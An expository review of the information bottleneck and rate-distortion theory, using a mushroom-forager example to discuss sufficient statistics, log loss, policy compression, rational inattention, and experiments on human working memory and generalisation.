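Statisticians had a concept of relevance long before the information bottleneck. A summary of X is a sufficient statistic for Y if it loses no information about Y, and the coarsest such summary is the minimal sufficient statistic. The forager's minimal sufficient statistic is colour. If X is a hundred flips of a coin and Y is the coin's bias, it is the number of heads, because the order of the flips gives no further information about the bias.

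Shamir and colleagues prove that, among representations that keep all the available information about Y, those with the lowest rate are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics. The bottleneck approaches these statistics as β grows without limit. At lower values of β, it gives approximate versions that keep only part of the information.

The approximate versions are often more useful because exact sufficiency is so strict. If large mushrooms were edible 0.1 percentage points more often than average for their colour, and small ones 0.1 points less often, the minimal sufficient statistic would have to include size. Including it would double the rate to 2 bits but add only about 0.000008 bits of information about edibility. The bottleneck would leave out size until β reached about 90,000.

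### Compression under logarithmic loss

Linking mutual information to prediction gives it a more concrete meaning as a measure of success. Suppose a decoder receives t and assigns a probability q(y) to each possible value y of the target. Its logarithmic loss, or log loss, is log₂(1/q(y)), where y is the true value. A decoder that gives the true value a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits.

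The decoder minimises its average log loss by using the true probabilities p(y|t), which gives a loss of H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(T;Y). The encoder that keeps the most information about Y at a given rate therefore also allows the lowest log loss. A forager who remembers colour perfectly has an average loss of 0.469 bits, which no memory can reduce because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. With the 10% error rate, the loss is 0.680 bits. The difference of 0.211 bits is the average of the divergence that emerged as the distortion function, so the bottleneck's distortion is the part of the log loss that a better memory could avoid.

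Information theorists call this kind of problem remote source coding. The decoder has to estimate Y, which the encoder observes only indirectly, through X. For example, an engineer might compress a noisy recording for someone who wants the original sound. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) presents remote source coding under log loss as the practical problem that the bottleneck solves. As with R(D), codes for long blocks of events can approach the bottleneck's trade-off but cannot beat it.

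The justification from coding came after the method. Zaidi and colleagues note that intuition about meaning and relevance seems to have motivated the original choice of mutual information. *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems* (2025) traces the link to coding back to Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, and credits Courtade and Weissman with stating it in terms of log loss.

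Encoding events one at a time can change which features a system should keep, as the previous section showed, but it doesn't give the system a reason to keep details that a sufficient summary leaves out. Armstrong proves that, under log loss and with finitely many possible targets, replacing X with a sufficient summary leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged at every block length. For example, a forager who encodes one mushroom at a time still gains nothing from looking at its size.

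Log loss is partly defensible even for people who care about some other loss. Zaidi and colleagues cite a proof that, for a yes-or-no target, minimising log loss also minimises an upper bound on any loss that is smooth, convex and lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) applies such guarantees to the bottleneck. But the actual loss can be far below the upper bound, so relevant information may still differ from useful information.

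### The deterministic variant

The bottleneck's best encoders are usually random. Random errors reduce the rate, I(X;T), but not the number of states the memory needs. With a 10% error rate, the forager's memory is "brown" half the time and "red" half the time, so its entropy, H(T), is still 1 bit.

Strouse and Schwab argue that people are often more interested in the resources needed to hold a representation, such as the number of neurons or clusters, than in the information it transmits. They therefore replace the rate with the entropy and minimise

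H(T) − βI(T;Y).

H(T) equals I(X;T) plus H(T|X), which measures the encoder's randomness. Penalising H(T) instead of I(X;T) removes the benefit of that randomness, so the best encoder assigns each x to a single t. It picks the t with the highest value of ln p(t) − βD(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). The first term favours common representations, so they tend to absorb more values of x while rare ones tend to disappear.

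In the mushroom world, only two encoders are ever best under this objective. The forager stores nothing until β reaches 1/0.531, or 1.88, and stores colour perfectly after that. When β is between 1.56 and 1.88, an unreliable memory is best under the ordinary method, while storing nothing is best under the deterministic variant.

Strouse and Schwab compared the information bottleneck with its deterministic variant on randomly generated distributions. The two did about equally well when judged by I(X;T), but the deterministic variant did far better when judged by H(T). It was also faster, averaging 6 minutes rather than 171. The right objective depends on the use. The rate, I(X;T), is the right quantity to minimize when the goal is to transmit less data and long blocks can be encoded together, while the entropy, H(T), is closer to the space needed to store one event at a time.

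### Learning from a limited sample

So far we have assumed that the joint distribution p(x,y) is known. In practice people estimate it from examples, and there may be far too few to estimate the probability of every pair. Shamir and colleagues showed that the method can still work. For an encoder chosen in advance, their bound on the error in estimating I(T;Y) from m examples shrinks roughly as log(m)/√m. The bound grows with the number of values T can take, but does not depend on the number of values of X. A forager with a two-state memory can therefore estimate how informative that memory is without seeing every kind of mushroom.

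A guarantee is harder to give when the same examples are also used to choose the encoder, because the encoder may fit chance patterns in the sample. Shamir and colleagues bound this error too, and the bound increases with I(X;T). This is a reason to compress even when memory is plentiful, since an encoder that keeps less information about X has less opportunity to fit chance patterns.

These bounds are too loose to be useful as numerical estimates. With ten thousand mushrooms and a two-state memory chosen in advance, the bound on the error at 95% confidence is about 1.6 bits, which is more than the 1-bit entropy of edibility itself. The actual error would typically be around 0.01 bits.

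### When the target is a function of the source

Varying β from low to high traced out every useful memory in the mushroom world. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found that it does not do so when X determines Y exactly. If all brown mushrooms are edible and all red ones poisonous, each bit of information about colour is also a bit about edibility, up to the 1 bit there is to know. The trade-off curve therefore rises in a straight line with a slope of 1 and then becomes flat.

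When the trade-off curve is a straight line, each stored bit adds the same amount of relevant information, so the forager should store nothing if β is below 1 and store colour perfectly if β is above 1. At β = 1, these two options and every rate between them are equally good. No value of β makes a half-bit memory the only best choice, even though such a memory can be optimal for its rate.

The repair that Kolchinsky and colleagues propose is to square the rate. In the notation used here, with β on the relevant information, the objective becomes

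I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y).

Each further bit of rate now adds a larger penalty than the one before, so each β has a single best rate even where the curve is straight. On the line with slope 1, the objective at a rate of r bits is r² − βr, which is lowest at r = β/2. Setting β to 1 gives the half-bit memory, and setting it to 2 gives the full bit.

The problem affects much of machine learning, including theories of deep learning built on the information bottleneck. Each image in a typical labelled dataset appears once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image as far as the data can show. If the relationship between image and label is only slightly noisy, the curve is nearly straight, and almost every β gives a solution close to the same corner.

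Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the repair, a squared objective, on images of handwritten digits, using a network that passed information through two noisy units. With the ordinary objective they could find only three solutions: no compression, one cluster of internal states for each of the ten digits, and a single cluster for everything. With the squared objective they also found intermediate solutions, such as six clusters or three.

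These clusters were not especially meaningful. One three-cluster solution put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues consider photographs of border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. If the classes are equally common, merging collies with teapots loses exactly as much information as merging collies with retrievers. The bottleneck measures similarity by how much the predictions p(y|x) overlap, and with exact labels the predictions for different classes don't overlap at all. If the people labelling the photographs sometimes mistook collies for retrievers, merging the two breeds would lose less information than merging collies with teapots.

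A half-bit memory can also take more than one form. The forager could misremember colour 11% of the time, or store it perfectly half the time and leave the memory blank otherwise. Both forms have the same rate and the same information about edibility, so the objective scores them equally, even after the repair. The deterministic variant has the same difficulty in tracing its curve, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that squaring H(T) helps there too.

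### Choosing the target

The bottleneck replaces the choice of a distortion function with the choice of Y, but not every Y separates relevant details of the source from irrelevant ones. If Y is X itself, the objective reduces to (1 − β)I(X;T), which treats every detail alike.

A recorded target may also contain more information than people want. Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, point out that documents can be grouped by subject or by writing style, and that a "pure" variable for the intended grouping is often unavailable. They add a second variable that the representation should lose information about. They tested this on messages from two online discussion groups about computer hardware, one for IBM-compatible machines and one for Macs, using messages about science as examples of what to ignore. Accuracy in sorting the messages into the two groups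 rose from about 55% to about 63%. But someone must then also choose the irrelevant variable and decide how much weight to give it.

Observing a representation does not reveal its target either. When any rule sorts the values of X into groups and Y is the name of the group, storing the group is the best encoder for every β above 1. Every such grouping is therefore optimal for some target, just as every encoder is optimal for some distortion function.

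Strouse and Schwab suggest what the animal will sense a short time later as a target for sensory neurons. This target needs no labels, but it leaves open how far ahead to look and which parts of the future count. Both must be specified before the bottleneck can be applied. Natural selection may have settled them for animals, and the training objective may have settled them for trained networks.

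## Is relevant information the same as useful information?

In the information bottleneck, information is relevant if it improves predictions of the target. It is useful only if better predictions lead to better actions, and sometimes they don't. Suppose the forager incurs a loss of 10 for eating a poisonous mushroom and 1 for skipping an edible one. Brown mushrooms are poisonous one time in ten, so the expected loss is 1.0 for eating one and 0.9 for skipping it. For a red mushroom, the expected loss is 9 for eating it and 0.1 for skipping it. A forager who knows the colour therefore skips every mushroom. So does a forager who doesn't, because the expected loss for a mushroom of unknown colour is 5 for eating it and 0.5 for skipping it. Both lose 0.5 per mushroom on average, so the 0.531 bits that colour gives about edibility don't reduce the forager's loss.

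Now suppose both mistakes carry a loss of 1. The forager who knows the colour eats the brown mushrooms and skips the red ones, which cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. In general, if the loss from eating poison is C times the loss from missing a meal, a mushroom is worth eating only if its probability of being edible is above C/(C+1). Brown mushrooms are worth eating when C is below 9.

A tiny amount of information can also be very useful. Suppose that in another wood one mushroom in a thousand is deadly, eating it causes a loss of 500, and a ring on the stem always identifies it. The ring provides only 0.011 bits about which mushrooms are safe. But a forager who ignores it eats every mushroom and loses 0.5 per mushroom on average, while one who checks for it loses nothing. That reduction is larger than the 0.4 that colour provided with equal losses.

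Useful information is always relevant if the loss depends only on the action and Y. An observation that leaves the probabilities of Y unchanged cannot change which action is best.

Information that is useless alone may become useful in combination. With costs of 10 and 1 again, suppose 80% of edible mushrooms and 20% of poisonous ones smell pleasant, whatever their colour. A pleasant smell alone raises the probability of being edible only to 0.8, so the forager still skips everything. But a brown mushroom with a pleasant smell is edible with probability 0.973 and worth eating. Knowing both features cuts the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.24, although neither feature saves anything by itself. A system that discarded each feature because it was useless alone would lose this saving.

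### Distortion as lost utility

Rate-distortion theory can measure usefulness if we derive the distortion function from the costs. Let the representation be an action a, and let u(x,a) be the expected utility of taking that action after seeing x. The distortion is the utility lost by not taking the best action:

d(x,a) = max u(x,·) − u(x,a).

With costs of 10 and 1, skipping has a distortion of 0 for both colours, while eating has a distortion of 0.1 for brown mushrooms and 8.9 for red ones. Skipping is best for either colour, so R(0) = 0, and the forager needs no information about colour to act as well as someone who sees it. With equal costs, the wrong action has a distortion of 0.8 for either colour, and R(0) is 1 bit.

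*An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* (Futrell, 2021) uses this kind of distortion to explain slips in speech. The action is the word a person says, and its distortion is how much worse it is than the best word. Two words are similar if confusing them does little harm, so a speaker with limited capacity confuses similar words most often. Futrell uses the model to explain why people find it hard to name the ink color when the word "blue" is printed in red.

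The bottleneck is the special case in which the action is to assign a probability to every value of Y, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value. After seeing x, the best assignment is p(y|x), and the average utility lost by using p(y|t) instead is the bottleneck's distortion. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) reaches the same form for communication systems.

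Some decisions have logarithmic utility. Suppose a gambler can bet on whether each mushroom is edible at even odds, splits all the money between the two outcomes, and wants it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. A gambler who knows the colour should put 90% on the likelier outcome, and the money then doubles 0.531 times per bet on average. Without the colour, it does not grow. Here each bit of relevant information adds one doubling. The forager's decision instead has a threshold. With losses of 10 and 1, raising the probability that a mushroom is edible from 0.5 to 0.9 does not change the best action, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.92 does.

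The bottleneck is still a cautious choice for an agent that does not yet know its costs. A representation that keeps all the information about Y supports the best action under any costs that depend only on the action and Y. If the representation leaves out some information, a bound cited in *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) still limits the resulting loss, but only loosely. For a forager with an empty memory and costs of 10 and 1, the bound allows a loss of 4.7 per mushroom, when the actual loss is zero.

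Walsh (2026), in *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, proposes that a compressed state is good enough if acting on it loses an acceptably small amount of expected utility. Distinctions that would not change the action can be dropped. By this standard, how much detail a system should keep can change with the stakes from one occasion to the next.

### Policy compression

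The theory of policy compression applies the same idea to how people learn and choose. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Its complexity is I(S;A), the information that the actions carry about the states. The state is the source and the action is the representation, so complexity is the rate. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, describe an agent that maximises

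average reward − (1/β) × I(S;A).

If Q(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, the best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)),

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states. This is the best encoder of rate-distortion theory with lost reward as the distortion. Using Q(s,a) instead of lost reward makes no difference, because the two differ only by an amount that depends on s, and that amount disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to 1.

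The factor P(a) is the same in every state, so it acts as a habit, favouring whatever the agent usually does. Suppose the forager's loss is 5 for eating poison and 1 for missing a meal. Eating a brown mushroom is now better than skipping it, with an expected loss of 0.5 against 0.9, but eating a red one has an expected loss of 4.5. The table gives the best policy at several values of β. Information is in nats in the formula and in bits in the table.

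| β | Brown mushrooms eaten | Information between colour and action, in bits | Expected cost per mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.73 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| no limit | 100% | 1 | 0.30 |

At every β in the table, the forager almost never eats a red mushroom. At low β, it also skips most or all of the brown ones. This is perseveration, which means repeating an action in states where another would earn more reward. It is the best policy for an agent whose objective penalizes information use this heavily, even though it looks like a failure to learn.

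Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, contrast this policy with the softmax rule, a common model of imperfect choice that leaves out P(a). When β is zero, a softmax agent chooses at random, so the forager would eat half of all mushrooms, with an expected loss of 1.5. A compressed policy at zero complexity skips them all, with an expected loss of 0.5. Neither policy uses any information about colour, so the softmax agent's extra loss comes from choosing at random. The two rules coincide if the best policy uses every action equally often, so experiments can distinguish them only when some actions are more common than others.

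Policy compression fits the standard theory less well when actions have lasting effects. In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) point out that changing the policy can then alter both the states an agent meets and the value of its actions. The source and the distortion function are therefore not fixed, although rate-distortion theory requires them to be. The survey also covers agents that compress their learned model of the environment instead of their policy.

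### An experiment on habit

Lai and Gershman tested these predictions on 200 people recruited online. People saw one of three images at a time and had to learn from feedback which of three keys earned a reward for each image. They usually had two seconds to respond.

In one task, the control condition gave each of three images its own winning key. In the other condition, one key won for all three images, and two of the images also had a second winning key. Every winning key paid every time, so for those two images the only reason to prefer the shared key was that people also used it for other images. They preferred it by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Neither the softmax model nor a model that combines reward learning with a limited working memory predicts this preference. People's key presses carried less information about the images in this condition than in the control condition, and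 people earned more.

Another task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Two of the images shared a winning key, and the third had a different one. Under time pressure, policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and reward by 0.49. People also pressed the shared key more often for the third image, where it was not the best choice. Their errors on the other two images did not change significantly, which the theory predicts because those errors were not towards a common key.

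The results are good evidence that overall frequency affects choice, but weaker evidence that people find the best trade-off between reward and complexity. A learner who gave a key some credit for its success with other images would also favour the shared key, without optimising anything. Lai and Gershman report that most participants fell short of the best reward for their policy complexity, and that several versions of their model fitted about equally well. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) had earlier reported the same kind of shortfall in both patients and healthy people. The patients had simpler policies and fell further short, but the two groups seemed to lie on a single curve.

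### Rational inattention

Economists use the same mathematics in rational inattention, a theory that Christopher A. Sims developed to explain why people respond slowly and erratically to information they could easily look up. In *Rational inattention*, Sims (2005) models a person as a channel with limited capacity. In one example, a saver decides how much to spend now without knowing exactly how much money they have. The saver chooses how spending should depend on wealth, subject to a limit on the mutual information between the two. Other economists had assumed that the errors in people's observations follow a bell-shaped distribution. Sims showed that such errors are optimal if losses are quadratic, but that standard utility functions can lead to very different ones.

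In a review also called *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) give the formula for the best choice probabilities. It is the policy compression formula, with 1/β as the weight on information. They also explain why a rationally inattentive agent learns only what to do. It never receives two signals that lead to the same action, since telling them apart would waste information. Such agents often consider only a few of the actions open to them. A shop that could charge any price may alternate between a regular price and a sale price, much as the forager with a low β considers only skipping.

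In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) derives the textbook consumer as the limit of unlimited capacity and pure habit as the case of zero capacity. Some regularities in demand that economists treat as signs of rational choice appear at every capacity. They follow from the model's exponential formula and would appear even if the consumer's values were arbitrary, so finding them in someone's purchases does not show that the person is pursuing sensible goals.

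The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that information has a price per bit. Sims himself limits it to information that is already available and only needs attention. A clinical trial of a new drug and a glance outside to see if it is raining may each yield one bit, so the number of bits is not a useful guide to what information costs. Another objection, reviewed in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019), is that mutual information ignores how hard it is to tell two states apart. Under this measure, distinguishing two nearly identical shades costs as much as distinguishing black from white, if the probabilities are the same. A partial remedy is to estimate the price from people's choices, as in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), which allows the price to be lower when information is clearly organised.

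### Coarse beliefs and false beliefs

In the information bottleneck, goals determine what an agent keeps, but they do not distort what it believes. The prediction p(y|t) is a correct Bayesian posterior given the code, because it averages p(y|x) over all the values of x that produce t, weighted by how often each one does. The prediction is therefore calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 30% probability occur 30% of the time. It may still be coarse. If half of all mushrooms are edible, a forager with an empty memory can correctly believe that half are edible but cannot tell which ones.

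Beliefs can remain calibrated even when the code is biased toward avoiding the more harmful error. In the earlier forager example, the best encoder stored 33% of brown mushrooms as red, but only 0.8% of red ones as brown. A mushroom stored as "red" is edible 30% of the time, and one stored as "brown" is edible 89% of the time. A forager who believes these probabilities is not mistaken. Biased errors alone therefore don't show that a goal has produced false beliefs.

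Unequal losses also bias actions. If eating a poisonous mushroom carries a loss of 10 and refusing an edible one a loss of 1, the forager refuses brown mushrooms while correctly believing that nine in ten are edible. An observer might wrongly conclude that the forager thinks they are poisonous. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a model and an experiment to distinguish biased choices from distorted beliefs. Both supported the view that unequal losses lead people to make less harmful errors more often to avoid more harmful ones. In the model, an inherited cognitive bias could also distort beliefs, but beliefs often evolved in the correct direction unless the bias was strong.

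A false belief can improve decisions if the agent cannot adjust its decision rule. Suppose the forager eats any mushroom that seems more likely edible than not. With losses of 10 and 1 and true beliefs, this forager eats the brown mushrooms and loses 0.55 on average. Falsely believing that most brown mushrooms are poisonous would reduce the average loss to 0.5. *The subtleties of error management* makes the general point that theories in which evolution favours false beliefs because they prevent harmful mistakes have to assume some constraint on the capacity for Bayesian beliefs. Otherwise, an agent could keep accurate beliefs and act cautiously.

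The false belief is also suited to only one set of losses. If both mistakes now carried a loss of 1, the false belief would make the forager lose 0.5 per mushroom instead of 0.1. A calibrated belief would still be correct, and only the action would need to change. An agent with many goals therefore has more reason than an agent with one to keep its beliefs separate from its losses.

### When compressed beliefs are false

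The calibration guarantee applies to the true posterior p(y|t), but a real system may use something else. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* states that solving the bottleneck exactly seems impossible for complicated distributions, especially from samples alone. Machine-learning systems therefore often train a decoder to approximate the posterior. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) shows that the resulting gap is the divergence between the true posterior and the approximation.

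Suppose the forager with the biased memory forgets about the bias and takes "red" literally, as meaning a 10% chance of being edible instead of 30%. The error adds 0.15 bits to the average log loss, which cancels more than half of the 0.25 bits that the memory contains about edibility. The encoder is as good as before, but the decoder has a misspecified model of it. The same thing happens if the forager moves to a wood where brown mushrooms are more often poisonous and keeps using the old probabilities.

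Beliefs can also become false when a decoder outputs a single estimate. "Brown mushrooms are edible" is the best yes-or-no answer, and it is right 90% of the time. But a forager who treats it as certain will eat brown mushrooms even when the loss from poison is 10. Their average loss will be 0.55, which is worse than the 0.5 for someone who never looked at the colour. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* warns that a predictor designed only to minimise the number of wrong answers can have unlimited log loss.

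When errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, a single estimate can be deliberately biased. Suppose the forager has to state how many days a mushroom will keep, and each day of overestimation is nine times as bad as a day of underestimation. The best answer is the number of days that nine mushrooms in ten will outlast. That answer suits its purpose, but anyone who reads it as a typical shelf life will hold a false belief.

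Finally, an agent may have learned from too little data. A forager who sees five brown mushrooms has a 59% chance of finding them all edible. If that happens, a forager who trusts the observed frequency will believe that brown mushrooms are always safe. Compression can help because a coarser code leaves more examples for each belief. With 40 mushrooms spread evenly over all eight descriptions, each description has five examples. If the forager records only colour, each colour has twenty, and the chance that all twenty brown ones were edible is 12%.

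Walsh found a similar effect in a small simulation of repeated decisions. The system with a fixed, finely detailed code chose between hypotheses most accurately, but earned less overall than systems that adjusted their level of detail. This was partly because fine distinctions split its experience into too many separate cases. The simulation also penalized detail, so the result does not measure the effect on learning alone.

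When data are scarce, people can favour one answer even if both are equally likely beforehand. According to *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, even an ideal observer does this when the evidence is limited and asymmetric, meaning that observations can support one answer more strongly than the other. People in the paper's experiments showed a much larger imbalance than the ideal observer, and mistuned Bayesian strategies increased it.

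An agent's goals can also affect how much data it gets. A forager who skips every mushroom because the penalty for eating a poisonous one is 10 never finds out which ones were edible. If that forager starts with the false belief that most brown mushrooms are poisonous, nothing will correct it, and the forager will still hold it if the penalty later falls to 1.

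## Do human and animal perception discard what matters least?

A person who sees a few arrows for half a second and must then recall the direction of one will usually be slightly wrong. Psychologists use such errors to estimate how much information perception or memory can hold, and which mistakes it avoids best. They model perception as a channel with limited capacity, where the source X is the stimulus and the representation T is what the person perceives or remembers. They usually call the distortion function d(x,t) the cost function.

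### Estimating capacity and costs from errors

The size of people's errors puts a lower limit on their memory capacity. Suppose that arrow directions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, and that people's typical error is 15 degrees. Under squared error, the rate-distortion function then gives log₂(60/15), or 2 bits, as the smallest capacity that could keep errors this low.

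Researchers can learn more from the full pattern of errors. They choose a capacity and a cost function, compute the best encoder with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and add a rule for how people turn a percept into a response. They then adjust the capacity and costs to maximize the probability of the observed responses under the model.

This procedure assumes that people use their capacity perfectly. A larger memory that wasted some of its capacity could produce the same errors, and the estimate would be too low. The cost function is a worse problem, because some choice of costs will fit almost any pattern of errors. A proper test has to set the costs before looking at the errors, or change the costs and see whether the errors change as predicted.

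### Remembering arrows and lines

Sims, Jacobs and Knill (2012), in *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory*, fixed the cost function at squared error and varied the stimuli. (Chris R. Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist Christopher A. Sims.) Visual working memory holds what a person has just seen, ready for immediate use. If its capacity is fixed, it should become less precise as the stimuli become more varied, because the same number of bits has to cover a wider range. For example, with 2 bits of memory and 5 degrees of sensory noise, by their formula memory adds about 4 degrees of noise when the stimuli are arrows that vary by 15 degrees around vertical, and about 16 degrees when they vary by 60.

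Fourteen people saw one, two, four or eight coloured arrows for half a second. Half a second later one arrow reappeared at a different angle, and they judged whether it had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. Another fourteen people made similar judgements about the lengths of lines. Each person completed 3,584 trials over four days, two with a narrow range of stimuli and two with a range four times as wide. Even when people had only one item to remember, they were 3.5 percentage points less accurate for arrows and 5.7 points less accurate for lines with the wide range. With two items, the difference was about 7 points in both experiments.

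To check whether people did worse on the wide-range days simply because long lines and steeply tilted arrows are harder to judge, the researchers looked only at wide-range trials whose stimuli matched those of the narrow-range days. People were still less accurate on these trials, so their memory for a given arrow depended on which other arrows they had come to expect.

People also remembered unusual items as closer to the average than they really were, especially when they had many items to remember. An efficient memory should have this bias, because pulling an uncertain memory towards the average reduces the mean squared error, even though it makes the memory wrong in a predictable direction. The bias arises from how common each stimulus is, so it is not evidence that goals encourage false representations.

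People adjusted to the range of the stimuli roughly as an efficient memory would, but the theory did less well at explaining how they divided their capacity among several items. An equal split would have been most efficient in these experiments. In the best-fitting models, however, people could store many items imprecisely on some trials and a few items precisely on others.

### A fixed capacity or a price for precision

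People remember each item less precisely when they have more items to remember. The simplest explanation of this set-size effect is that they spread a fixed capacity across more items. Van den Berg and Ma, in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* (2018), object that this does not explain why the capacity would stay fixed, rather than increase when there is more to remember, as heart rate does during exercise. In their theory, the total can vary because the brain minimises the sum of the expected loss from errors and a penalty for the neural activity that precision requires.

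In most memory experiments, the researcher tests only one item, chosen at random. With eight items, each has a one in eight chance of being tested, so it is worth storing less precisely than a single item would be. Rate-distortion theory predicts the same result if each bit carries a penalty and capacity is not fixed. Suppose the forager memorises the freshness of several mushrooms and will later need to recall one, chosen at random. Freshness has a variance of 1, and the penalty for each bit equals 0.139 units of squared error. The best allocations are as follows.

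| Mushrooms to remember | Bits for each | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.29 |

Each additional mushroom reduces the number of bits stored about each of the others, as it would if capacity were fixed. But the total number of bits rises at first and then falls, because with eight mushrooms almost no single memory is worth the resources it takes.

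Van den Berg and Ma measured resources by the precision of memory instead of in bits, and found a similar rise and fall in the total. They reanalysed six experiments in which people reported a remembered colour or direction. On average, the estimated total resources were largest at 3.5 items. Their model also fitted the data better than one that divided a fixed total equally among the items.

A capacity estimate of 2 bits may therefore describe how much information people chose to encode in a low-stakes task, and they might encode more if the stakes were higher. This does not undermine the broader claim that perception trades accuracy against the resources it uses. The disagreement is over whether the brain holds the rate constant, or holds the trade-off parameter β constant and lets the rate vary.

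### The law of generalisation

A forager who falls ill after eating one mushroom will avoid others that look like it. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that such generalisation follows a universal law, in which the tendency to treat one stimulus as another falls exponentially with their distance in a "psychological space". He explained the law as a result of reasoning about which stimuli share the same consequences.

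Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), derives it from the cost of perceptual error instead. The derivation builds on earlier work in *Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (2016), which applied rate-distortion theory both to visual working memory and to absolute identification, where people have to name which member of a fixed set they have just seen or heard. People in such experiments confuse some pairs of stimuli more often than others. Shepard measured generalisation between two stimuli x and t by

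G = √[p(t|x) p(x|t) / (p(x|x) p(t|t))],

which compares how often people confuse the two with how often they identify each correctly. Now substitute the exponential formula for the best encoder. Each p(t) and Z(x) appears once above the line and once below, so they all cancel, and what remains is

G = exp(−(β/2) [d(x,t) + d(t,x) − d(x,x) − d(t,t)]).

If correct responses have zero distortion, and mistaking x for t has the same distortion as mistaking t for x, then generalisation between the two stimuli equals exp(−βd(x,t)), so it falls exponentially with the distortion d(x,t). Shepard's law is the special case in which distortion equals psychological distance.

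The formula also applies when one mistake is worse than the other. The forager with the biased memory stored 33% of brown mushrooms as red and 0.8% of red ones as brown, which gives a G of about 0.06. The two mistakes had distortions of 1 and 3, which average 2, and β was ln 4, so the formula gives 4 to the power −2, or 0.0625.

Sims fitted costs to nine published experiments on tastes, colours, musical timbres, vibrations on the skin and other stimuli. In each, generalisation fell almost exactly exponentially with the fitted cost. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fitted costs can reproduce almost any table of confusions if every pair of stimuli can have its own cost. Generalisation then follows a perfect exponential curve, whatever the participants did. Sims points out that the fitted model also predicted the individual confusions accurately, but giving each pair its own cost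 would ensure that too.

Two further tests were less circular. One used a 1955 experiment in which people identified spoken consonants through six levels of background noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the rate but leaves the penalties for confusing consonants unchanged. Under that assumption, the theory predicts how steeply generalisation falls at each noise level without further fitting, and the observed slopes were close to the predictions. Shepard's account treats this slope as a free parameter.

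The other test used the JPEG image format, which preserves broad patches of light and dark more accurately than fine detail. These priorities are explicit in its algorithm. Sims compressed photographs and recorded how often each shade of grey came out as another. The frequency of these confusions also fell exponentially as the errors became more serious. An exponential law can therefore arise without any reasoning about consequences, although this does not show that it arises that way in people.

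### Costs fixed in advance

*Exploring the Cost Function in Color Perception and Memory* (Sims, Ma and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed experiments in which people matched a patch of colour to a point on a wheel of 180 hues. The bias in people's matches depended on the hue. In the proposed cost function, the penalty for an error grows with its distance around the wheel, and there is an extra penalty if the error crosses a boundary between colour categories, such as from green to blue. The researchers located the categories using separate data, from a task in which people had clicked on the best example of each of six colour names.

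The model reproduced the biases well, but it fitted far worse without the extra penalty for crossing a boundary. The estimated capacity was 3.02 bits when the patch stayed in view, so people matched a colour imprecisely even while looking straight at it. When they had to remember the patch, the estimated capacity was 2.60 bits, and the estimated penalties hardly changed.

The researchers still had to fit how strongly each category affected the penalties for errors, and they could not explain why purple had no effect when people worked from memory. They also had no independent evidence that confusing colors from different categories does people any harm. They suggest, plausibly, that mistaking a ripe fruit for an unripe one matters more than mistaking one ripe shade for another, but the experiment did not involve choosing fruit.

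### Learning what to expect and what matters

If perception serves a person's goals, its precision should shift when the task changes. Bates, Lerch and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity* (2019) using computer-generated pictures of plants, after checking that people adapt to the plants they usually see.

In their first experiment, 324 people saw a plant for two seconds, and a second later they judged whether another plant had leaves of the same width. One group saw all widths equally often, while three other groups saw mostly plants with leaves close to a particular width. People in these three groups were right 84%, 81% and 78% of the time. On matched sets of plants, people who had seen all widths equally often were right only 75%, 71% and 73% of the time. The groups performed alike at the start, so the advantage must have come from learning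 during the experiment. People learned the range only approximately, since the fitted model implied that they expected about twice as much variation as there was. The estimated capacity was 2.26 bits.

The second experiment varied which feature mattered. Another 101 people learned to sort plants into two invented subspecies. Leaf width determined the subspecies for half of them, and leaf angle did for the rest. They then did a mixture of sorting and memory trials, and did not know which kind a trial would be until they had seen the plant. On a memory trial they had to notice any change in either feature.

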